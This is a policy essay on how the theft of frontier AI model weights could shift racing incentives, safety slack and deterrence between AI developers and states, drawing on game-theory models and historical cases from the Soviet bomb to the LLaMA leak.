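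A developer can also make its weights less useful to a terrorist by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. A thief can remove a stolen model's safety training but can't recover knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data strongly resisted harmful retraining and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still supply the missing information when running the model. Filtering also works better with fewer developers. A lone project can decide to filter its data, but if ten projects have comparable models and one doesn't filter, a terrorist group can try to steal that one.

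## How would the victim and its rivals react, and could a theft steady the balance?

A theft can hurt a leader even if the thief never catches up. A project with a long lead can use some of it for safety, for example by testing a model for months before training the next one. If a rival gets a copy, the leader will probably still finish first, but it can't slow down as much without risking its lead.

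### How much time the leader loses

In an example from an online discussion of AI security, Country X has a model that can do about 90% of the work of AI research. At full speed, X needs about four months to build a much better model, and another four to get from that model to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Country Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step would take it about 20 months. Without a theft, Y would first need about 18 months (probably between 12 and 24) to build a model as good as X's current one.

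Suppose Y steals X's model. On these estimates X finishes in 8 months and Y in 40, so the theft doesn't come close to changing the winner. But X can't be sure how fast Y will be. It thinks there is an 80% chance that each step will take Y between 5 and 80 months. If X wants to be reasonably safe, it has to plan around the early end of that range. The time it can afford to lose is then

slack = earliest time the rival is likely to finish − time the leader needs at full speed

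The original example mistakenly gives 5 to 80 months as the range for Y's whole path to superintelligence, although Y has two steps to complete. If the two steps turn out equally fast or slow, the range for both together is 10 to 160 months.

| | Original figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Y's earliest likely finish without a theft | 17 months | 22 months |
| Y's earliest likely finish after a theft | 5 months | 10 months |
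| Time X needs at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| X's slack without a theft | 9 months | 14 months |
| X's slack after a theft | −3 months | 2 months |
| Slack lost to the theft | 12 months | 12 months |

With the original figures, X might lose after a theft even at full speed, but with the corrected ones it has two months to spare. The theft reduces X's slack by 12 months in both columns because Y can skip the work of matching X's present model, which would have taken Y at least about a year.

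X also loses 12 months of slack under a different assumption about computing power. If research output grows with the square root of compute, each step takes Y about 9 months instead of 20, and after a theft Y would likely finish in about four and a half months at the earliest. X then has 8.5 months of slack without a theft and none after it, but the loss is still 12 months. A delay in using the copy reduces the loss, so if Y needs three months to get the stolen model running, X loses nine months of slack.

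X's slack determines how much of its computing power it can give to safety work. If its progress is proportional to the compute that remains, X could give 64% to safety without a theft and still finish within 22 months. After a theft it could give only 20%, because it would have to finish within 10 months.

The original example also concludes that both countries would think Y could easily win. The corrected figures make a win for Y less likely. X expects to take between 4 and 16 months and expects Y to take between 10 and 160, so Y wins only if X is unusually slow and Y is unusually fast. Both countries would be running the same model on the same problems, so whatever slowed X would probably slow Y too. X might still race, because its survival would be at risk if that turned out to be wrong.

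X would also need time to negotiate with Y, or to develop ways to check that each side keeps an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race takes time and resources away from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A race would also make the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety research, and encourage secrecy that makes public debate harder. But losing time does this harm only if the leader would have used it well, and a leader that meant to spend it preparing to dominate everyone else would not have.

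### Five projects with little slack to lose

Suppose instead that five projects each have as much compute as X, and the leader's closest rival is one month behind. The leader needs eight months to reach superintelligence and the rival needs nine. Even if the leader trusts those estimates completely, it has one month of slack and can spend about 11% of its compute on safety. If the closest rival steals the leader's model, the leader loses that slack.

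The leader's slack depends on its fastest rival, so a theft reduces that slack only if the thief becomes faster than every rival the leader already had. A theft by an outsider with a fifth of the compute would not reduce it, because the outsider would probably need about 40 months and the leader already had a competitor that needed nine. A state with far more chips than any of the five companies could reduce the leader's slack even in a crowded field.

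*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If so, a theft reduces the time for safety less among five near-equal projects than it does for a lone leader, partly because competition has already used up most of that time. A lone leader may start to hurry because of the theft.

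### When is it rational to speed up?

A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a simple way to work out when a country should race. Two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is less than one half. If the other country is keeping to the baseline, accelerating pays when

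(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. When it is larger than c, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

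Abraham and colleagues did not include theft or a country that starts ahead, but we can add both by changing the leader's chances. The figures below are invented, with c set at 15.

| Situation | Leader's chance of winning at baseline pace | Leader's chance if it accelerates | A − B | Gain from accelerating | Leader's best choice if the rival is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 95% | 99% | 80 | 3.2 | Baseline |
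| One theft, then good security | 60% | 85% | 80 | 20 | Accelerate |
| Thefts the leader can't stop | 60% | 85% | 20 | 5 | Baseline |

A theft has two opposite effects on the leader's incentive to race. It makes the race closer, so speed matters more to who wins. But if the loser can steal the winner's next model too, winning is hardly better than losing, and the leader has less reason to take risks to win. The leader therefore races when it has lost one model but expects to keep the next. The American company in *AI 2027* is roughly in this position after China's theft, when the government tightens the company's security.

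The last column depends on the thief being careful. If the leader expects the thief to accelerate, both countries will face the added risk anyway, so the leader does better by accelerating in all three rows.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between steady development and accelerating until one of them builds AGI, so restraint depends on what each country earns in the meantime. With x at 0.2, A − B at 80, c at 15 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in any round, restraint is stable if steady development earns a country at least one unit more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, steady development has to earn at least nine units more. A theft that brings AGI closer therefore makes restraint harder to sustain. Each country can also deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, but only if it can detect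 the other's acceleration.

The effect of a theft also depends on the risk of disaster at the time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the better of their models passes the level that safety research has made safe, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If that danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can settle into a pattern in which the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races until it catches up with the leader. After that, both pause if they are close to the safe level and race if they are far beyond it.

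Fudenberg and Koh did not model theft, but it would have the same effect as the follower suddenly catching up. Both companies could keep pausing if the leader had paused just beyond the safety threshold, but they would race if it had paused far beyond it. Stealing a dangerous model could therefore start a race, while stealing a fairly safe one might not.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Each company may still expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down, and a company whose weights had just been stolen would have much more reason to expect this.

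### Suspected thefts and undetected ones

A leader doesn't need proof of a theft to act on one. In the table above, accelerating gains the leader 3.2 if there has been no theft and 20 if there has been one followed by good security. If q is the probability that the theft happened,

expected gain from accelerating = 3.2 + 16.8 × q

With c at 15, the leader accelerates when it thinks a theft is more than about 70% likely. If it takes the danger less seriously and sets c at 8, the threshold falls to 29%. A leader could therefore start racing because it couldn't rule out a theft, even if none had happened.

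An undetected theft doesn't provoke a reaction, but it causes the leader to overestimate its lead. X might devote 64% of its compute to safety and plan to finish in 22 months, even though Y could finish in as few as 10. If X discovered the theft halfway through, it would have to abandon much of its safety work in a hurry.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that such uncertainty in the period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation, and that faster development could make relations more stable by bringing clarity. A theft would give the thief some of that clarity, since it could test the model itself, but would leave the victim with less, because the victim would no longer know what its rival could do.

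Better information doesn't always help either. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies decide when to stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. Each is unsure whether the other is rational, meaning it would stop once it learned its rival had. If they have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never. At moderate trust, faster news about the other company can at first make early stopping impossible, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes stable again only when the news travels fast enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew attention to this odd result in the newsletter *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026).

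Spying might give a state this intermediate level of transparency, in which it learns about its rival's decisions a few weeks late. It isn't obvious how discovering a theft would affect trust in this theoretical model. Stealing a valuable AI model is rational, so the theft isn't evidence that the thief would race towards its own destruction. But a government whose best model has just been stolen is unlikely to distinguish willingness to steal from willingness to race that far.

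An experiment with human players gives some support to the hope that a theft could make the thief more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, so a state that caught up by stealing a model might take fewer risks afterwards. But players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If the victim treats the theft as an attack and responds with reckless development, the thief may do the same. Ministers deciding about superintelligence would also have far more at stake than the participants did.

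### Retaliation and sabotage

The victim can also try to slow the thief by attacking the data centres that run the stolen model. In the example of X and Y, suppose X disables half of Y's chips. If Y's progress is proportional to its compute, its earliest likely finish moves from 10 months to 20, and X gets back 10 of the 12 months of slack it lost. That gives X a strong incentive to sabotage Y. In the field of five near-equal projects, the same attack on one thief would gain the leader almost nothing, because other competitors would still be about as close.

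Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect sabotage even without a theft. They argue that a state can't tolerate a rival that is about to build superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate others or might lose control of it. They therefore expect states to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects, with methods ranging from covert interference with training to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep the peace if each side knew what the other would do at each stage of escalation.

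Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep their weights away from terrorists, but they think it implausible that a developer could keep out a superpower. They also think that trying would raise the risk of escalation. This is nearly the opposite of the usual view, in which security against the strongest states is the final goal.

Their reason is that a state with no quiet way to stop a rival may turn to violence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is critical of MAIM, similarly warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which could lead to nuclear war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends MAIM, argues that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing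 their best models. By this argument, theft may be dangerous for the leader but less dangerous than a preventive war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that threats of sabotage would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. In Mazarr's view, both sides would also watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could set off an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when a state had to strike or surrender.

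Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect the final stage, in which AI does AI research without people, to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to respond. A theft slightly weakens Mazarr's objection about intelligence, because the victim knows exactly which model the thief started with. But it doesn't know how many chips the thief is using or what the thief has built since, which it would need to know before deciding to attack.

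According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and can sabotage it. A theft improves only the thief's view of its rival's work. If the victim responds by isolating its data centres, the thief may lose both that view and its means of sabotage. The standoff could then be less stable than before the theft, even though the two countries' models are closer in ability.

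Mutual sabotage is also the expected result in another RAND model, from Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The United States and China would have the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The prospect of decisive new weapons and the option of striking first both make this worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI models. A theft could increase the sense of shared danger if the stolen model seemed likely to spread further. If the thief kept it secure, the victim would probably see the theft as a gain for its enemy and so have no reason to cooperate.

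Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect themselves by dispersing their data centres and making society more resilient. These protections would also reduce the damage from a theft, since a country that can withstand an attack by a rival with equal AI has less to fear from losing its lead. But resilience takes years to build, and a victim would want it within months.

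### Theft as a check on a lone project

Some people think the possibility of theft makes the world safer. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so they would all have an enormous incentive to race. Better security moves the world towards the second extreme.

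In RAND's formula, perfect security raises A and lowers B, because the winner keeps its advantage for longer and the loser spends longer without AGI while its rival has it. Insecure weights have the opposite effect, as in the last row of the table above, where the leader can't stop further thefts and prefers to be careful.

The post acknowledges that this argument would also lead us to expect companies to hold back, which they have not done. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI, even though states could probably steal models from any leading laboratory at the time. A likely explanation is that theft threatens military advantage much more than sales. A foreign government with a stolen copy can search for flaws in weapons, but it would need huge data centres and willing customers to take OpenAI's business. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to keep building models that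 they expect a state to steal. Poor security may discourage a government from spending heavily on a secret military project, but it seems to do little to slow the companies that now build most frontier models.

Access might also make rivals less afraid. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each invests more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing, becomes more worried and invests even more. If each could examine the other's best model, both would learn that they were level and could stop escalating. Counting a rival's nuclear missiles can calm an arms race in the same way.

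The comparison with missiles fails in two ways. An inspector only counts missiles, while a thief who examines a stolen model can also use it. And a country with several thousand nuclear weapons gains very little from more, but a country with an advanced AI model can use it to build a better one. A government that knows a rival has the same model may therefore conclude that the rival could be ahead in six months. The thief also learns only about the model it stole, so it may be wrongly reassured if the victim has a newer one on another system.

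The remaining argument is that a theft could help prevent dictatorship. Forethought considered it possible that one project could become a world government in practice. Everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled it. People behave decently partly because they need others' cooperation, and someone with enough AI workers and soldiers would no longer need it. A second project with an equal model could resist, and a theft could create such a project. Some of the spies who gave American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union wanted to end a monopoly for a similar reason.

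### Who would hold the copy?

If a foreign government steals a company's model and keeps it secret, two organisations control it instead of one, and nobody else gains any say. The foreign government can now defend itself against the leading project, which may matter a great deal if that project wanted to conquer it. But it has little reason to protect people in the project's home country. If the victim's government was already inclined to abuse its AI, it could use the theft to justify emergency powers, while the foreign government used its copy to watch dissidents.

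The thief may also be worse than the victim. A state that removes the model's safety training and hurries to catch up becomes a second project that could lose control of its AI. Whether that is better than a monopoly depends on who holds the monopoly and who breaks it. Someone who fears a dictatorship run by the leading company may welcome a theft by a democracy, but some of the states most capable of stealing the model are already dictatorships.

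Sharing by agreement could spread power without these drawbacks. A lone project could license its model to many companies and let them adapt it, while keeping the safeguards in place. Governments could give each other supervised access to their best models, so that each could judge the other's progress without taking a copy. But they would find it hard to verify that the model on offer is the best one and that nobody has weakened it for the inspection. Researchers are working on ways for outsiders to examine a model without seeing its secrets, but a suspicious government might not trust these methods yet.

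Unlike a theft, an agreement also needs the leader's consent. The leader most likely to abuse its power is presumably also the least willing to share it, so agreement may fail when a check is most needed. The threat of theft could help, because a leader that expects its model to be stolen anyway gives up less by sharing it on terms it can influence. An actual theft helps less. In the example of X and Y, it cuts the time X can count on for reaching a bargain from 22 months to 10.

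## What do past thefts from monopolies and from crowded fields show?

No one is known to have stolen a leading laboratory's current weights, so evidence about what such a theft would change has to come from older technologies and weaker models. Soviet spies took atomic secrets from the only country then close to building a bomb. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for enriching uranium when at least five states already had nuclear weapons. East Germany stole from Western industry for decades. In 2023 and 2024, two AI companies lost control of models they had shared with selected outsiders.

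### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union started with good physicists but almost no bomb project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, estimated that the whole effort involved about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945, when the Americans were a few months from their first test.

The Soviet Union had received valuable intelligence years earlier and made little use of it. In October 1941 the British spy John Cairncross passed on a secret report concluding that a bomb could be made with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima, almost four years after the report arrived.

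The most useful secrets came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in its British team, told the Soviets that plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, which can make a simple plutonium bomb go off too early and fizzle. Soviet scientists could not have measured this themselves, because they had no plutonium. Fuchs also described in detail the American solution, a bomb that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. According to *Atomic spies*, his information confirmed a report on the same design from Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist. Having a second source must have helped convince Beria, who was so suspicious that after the first Soviet test he asked a scientist who had watched an American one whether the two explosions had looked alike.

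That test, on 29 August 1949, used a bomb based on the American plutonium design. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had copied the design to save time.

Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had most of the work to do. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get its uranium. A Soviet mission to Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this find alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of whom were looking for uranium or mining it. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

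Holloway thought the stolen secrets had saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* gives historians' estimate as one to two years. That range seems reasonable. The Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design in September 1951, so the copied design can hardly have saved much more than two years, though other intelligence may have sped up work on the second bomb too.

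The American monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test to the first Soviet one. If it would otherwise have lasted one or two years longer, the theft shortened it by a fifth to a third. The Americans thought they had lost more time than that, because the CIA had just given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Most of the gap between that date and the actual test was a forecasting error. The test was late by Kurchatov's original schedule, which promised a bomb by 1947.

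The United States stayed ahead after its monopoly ended. It had well over a hundred bombs in 1949, and the Soviet Union needed years to build a comparable stockpile. The discovery of the theft also contributed to the arms race. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the confession may or may not have affected that decision, but the case certainly influenced Truman's next directive on the weapon.

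Hall said in the 1990s that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly. The historian John Earl Haynes told Smithsonian Magazine that others had the same motive. Hall suggested that without the theft, the United States might have dropped a bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. If the theft saved the Soviet Union one or two years, it could have deterred such an attack only between August 1949 and August 1951 at the latest. The Korean War began in that period, so the suggestion isn't absurd. But some historians think that having the bomb also made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion. If so, the theft may have helped to start the war.

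### Khan's centrifuges

Pakistan decided to build a nuclear bomb in about 1972. It had no enrichment technology, and the countries that had it would not share it. Its position was like that of the outsider facing five closed AI laboratories.

From 1972 Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), URENCO's Dutch partner asked Khan in late 1974 to translate documents about two advanced German designs, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, attributes this access to a misunderstanding about his security clearance. His employers also let him take documents home to translate.

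Khan left the Netherlands for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. The contacts may have been almost as useful as the blueprints, since Pakistan could not make many of the parts. Among much else, it bought 6,200 steel tubes and electrical equipment to control the centrifuge motors. Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than 28 months after he left. A weapon took much longer. According to Laufer, Pakistan first had enough highly enriched uranium for one in the mid-1980s. Khan said in a television interview, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) publicised, that the weapon was ready in December 1984. He had reason to boast, but the two dates roughly agree.

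There seems to be no good estimate of how many years the theft saved, and it may be fewer than the story suggests. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues from the history of twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help. If that was already true of Pakistan in the 1970s, the theft brought its bomb forward but did not make it possible.

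Other countries also obtained URENCO designs, with very different results. Iran and Libya got theirs through Khan's network, and Iraq got its from German experts in a separate leak. The dates in the table come from Laufer and from Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

| Country | When it obtained designs or machines | What it had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | First enriched uranium in April 1978 |
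| Iran | About 1987 | Enrichment plant still under construction in February 2003 |
| Iraq | 1980s | Planned a group of 500 centrifuges for 1996, but the 1991 Gulf War and inspections came first |
| Libya | 1997 | Newer parts and a machine shop still in their boxes in January 2004 |

Pakistan had an engineer who had worked with centrifuges, a list of suppliers and a government that gave him his own laboratory. Libya made no real progress in six years, even with money and 20 assembled centrifuges.

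The theft greatly changed the balance between Pakistan and India but hardly affected the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. When it tested five more in May 1998, Pakistan responded within three weeks with six tests of its own. The United States had cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 after learning of the enrichment plant, but once the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions.

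The designs spread because Pakistan improved on them. In the mid-1980s it moved to a centrifuge that could spin twice as fast, which left Khan with spare parts for the older model. He sold these to Iran and later supplied Libya, reportedly earning over $100 million from Libya alone. American intelligence officials had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could watch what he did, yet Western agencies still missed that he had gone from buying to selling. An AI thief that has moved on to a better model could similarly sell its old one, and because models can be copied, its supply would not be limited as Khan's was.

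Pakistan may also have stolen a newer centrifuge design. *Nuclear Fuel*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?*, noted that a later Pakistani centrifuge resembled one that URENCO developed between 1979 and 1983, after Khan had left. If Pakistan did copy it, the 1975 blueprints had not been enough to keep its programme up to date.

### What East Germany gained from steady theft

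When there is only one theft, historians have to guess what would have happened without it. East Germany stole so much, in so many industries, that economists could estimate the effect statistically. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

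The data come from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, whose foreign branch logged each item its informants sent. The working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), counts 189,725 items between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's own keywords to match them to 16 industries. For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, the output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. They then tested whether East Germany caught up faster in the industries about which it had recently received more information:

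change in the West–East productivity gap over three years = β × (stolen items / East German output) + controls

The controls include patents, the initial gap, and lasting differences between industries. The estimated β is −0.049, and a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced the gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale.

This correlation could mislead, because the Stasi might have placed more spies in industries where it expected East Germany to fall behind, or informants might have found more to steal where the West was inventing more. Glitz and Meyersson used two sources of variation that the Stasi's current priorities should not have affected. One was the information expected from informants already in place in 1970. The other was the information lost when productive informants stopped reporting, for example because they retired. Both gave larger effects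 than the simple estimate, but not significantly larger. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen information. On average, the spying had no significant effect on the gaps between West Germany and those countries.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In 1989 West German industry was 2.89 times as productive as East German industry. By the working paper's figures, the ratio would have been about 3.07 without espionage, so East Germany's relative productivity would have been about 6% lower. The published estimate of the effect is more than twice as large. The smaller estimate equals about four years of the catching up that East Germany did during the 1980s. That isn't much for two decades of spying on this scale, but the Stasi's operating budget was small enough that the spying was probably still a very good investment.

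The gains were also uneven. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed for quality as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. In electronics and computing, the industry the Stasi spied on most, the West's productivity advantage grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, but it would have reached 562% without espionage. So theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West in the fastest-moving industry but did not stop it.

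East German espionage had its largest effect in industries where the country was already closest to the West, and no significant effect in those where it was furthest behind. Estimating the benefit by subtracting one lag from another would suggest the opposite. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received. Running a copied model takes much less understanding, so the finding probably applies more to algorithmic secrets than to weights.

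Glitz and Meyersson also found no sign that espionage helped East Germany most in industries that could import little. That pattern should appear if theft is worth less to someone who can get the same thing legally. They suggest that stolen know-how may also have been more useful alongside imported equipment, which would cancel out the substitution effect. The best data on industrial theft therefore don't support the substitution argument, but it could still hold for AI models, since a downloaded model can replace a stolen one much more directly than an imported machine can replace a blueprint.

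Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for significantly fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. "It's a way to keep up," Meyersson said in an article that OODA Loop reposted, adding that it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis gave the example of East Germany's attempt to make an advanced memory chip, which ran into serious trouble even though spies delivered designs and samples.

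East German spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity, because companies in the two countries hardly competed. Victims in open markets suffer more. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) studied 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, with no such fall at companies where the spying failed. American exports in the affected industries fell by about 40% over a decade, and world exports by 10%. The paper found no evidence that China, which benefited in 80% of the cases, gained market share.

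So a victim can lose much more than the thief gains, and measuring only how many months the thief advances leaves out that loss. The export figures are less reliable than the company figures, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. Revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spent relatively little on research, where a company might depend on one established technology for years. An AI company replaces its best model every few months, which should limit the commercial damage from losing one.

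### Two leaked models

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to download them on the forum 4chan. gHacks' *Brace for impact* shows that by the next day a user was running the smallest version in 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end gaming card could provide.

The public already had open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, but LLaMA was considerably better for its size. Within weeks developers had adapted it to run on laptops, and Stanford researchers had trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions, for less than $600. Alpaca may not have resulted from the leak, because researchers could get LLaMA with Meta's permission. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Meta did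 not become more secretive after the leak. It told CyberScoop that it aimed to share such models with researchers, and in July 2023 it published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The leak therefore gave the public LLaMA's abilities at most four and a half months early, unless it persuaded Meta to publish Llama 2.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model belonging to the French company Mistral to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built by training Llama 2 further and had finished in September 2023. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but did not demand the model's removal.

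Hobbyists liked the model and made their own versions. But they already had Llama 2 and Mixtral, a strong model that Mistral had published in December, and within three months Meta published Llama 3, which was better. The leak gave the public a model this good less than three months early, compared with at most four and a half months for LLaMA. One would expect this gain to shrink as good open models become more common, but a difference of a few weeks between two cases is very weak evidence.

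Neither leak is strong evidence about what the theft of a frontier model would do today. OpenAI released GPT-4, a far stronger model, less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked, and Mistral's model was also well short of the frontier. Neither leaked model could have sped up AI research much or carried out a serious cyberattack by itself. Both leaks also gave the weights to everyone at once, so no state or company gained the advantage over others that it would get by stealing a model in secret.

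### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

Somebody still has to build a bomb from a stolen design, whereas stolen model weights are ready to run. This difference shows most clearly in how long each thief needed and what happened to the stolen material afterwards.

| What leaked | Time until first use | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| American plutonium bomb design, June 1945 | 50 months, to the first Soviet test | The Soviet Union tested a better design in 1951 |
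| URENCO centrifuge designs, December 1975 | 28 months, to the first enriched uranium | Khan's network was still selling machines based on them in 1997 |
| LLaMA weights, March 2023 | 1 day | Meta gave away a better model within five months |

Fuchs handed over his description of the bomb about six weeks before the Americans tested it. If the design had been as ready to use as a file of model weights, the Soviet Union would have caught up almost at once. It took four years because it still needed uranium, reactors and a workforce. The atomic case therefore probably understates how quickly a state with enough chips could use a stolen model, and it is a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets.

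Model weights also lose their value much faster than centrifuge designs. Khan's designs were over twenty years old when Libya bought machines based on them, and a centrifuge that could enrich uranium in 1978 could still do so in 1997. A language model of that age would be worthless to a company competing with current models. The old cases may therefore overstate how long a single theft matters in a race between AI developers, unless the thief uses the stolen model to build its successor.

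But a model only goes out of date where rivals or defences improve. A model that can help someone produce a known virus can still do so ten years later, just as a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. For such harm, Khan's centrifuges are the closer comparison, and people could keep buying a stolen model long after its developer had stopped using it.

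## In which world do breaches have the higher expected cost?

A theft from one of several near-equal projects usually shifts less power than a theft from a lone leader. It may also be more likely, because thieves have more places to steal from. To compare the two worlds, we have to multiply the chance of a theft by the harm it would do. With one project,

expected cost = p × C

where p is the chance that someone steals the project's model in a given period, such as a year, and C is the harm that follows. If N projects each have a chance p of losing a model, and a theft from one makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely, then

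chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As an invented example, suppose a lone project has a 10% chance of having its model stolen and the theft would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. Now suppose five projects share the lead, and each has a 20% chance of losing its model because it has less money for security. The chance that all five keep their models is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 67%.

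If only the first theft does harm, the two worlds have the same expected cost when

harm of the first theft with five projects / harm of a theft from a lone leader = 10% / 67% ≈ 15%

The diffused world therefore has the lower expected cost only if its first theft does less than about 15% of the harm that a theft does when one project leads. Some kinds of misuse would do the same harm in both worlds. In that case, the expected cost with five projects is 67, which is 6.7 times the expected cost with one leading project.

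The break-even ratio of 15% depends only on the two chances of theft. If a lone project had a 50% chance of losing its model, the ratio could not be lower than 50%, because the chance with several projects can't exceed 100%. The reported security ratings suggest that a determined state may well succeed against any leading laboratory, so the number of projects may matter much less for theft by states than in the example. It matters more for theft by criminals, whom the defences usually stop. If five projects each have a 1% chance of losing a model to a gang, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%, nearly five times the chance for a single project.

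### Shifts of power and misuse

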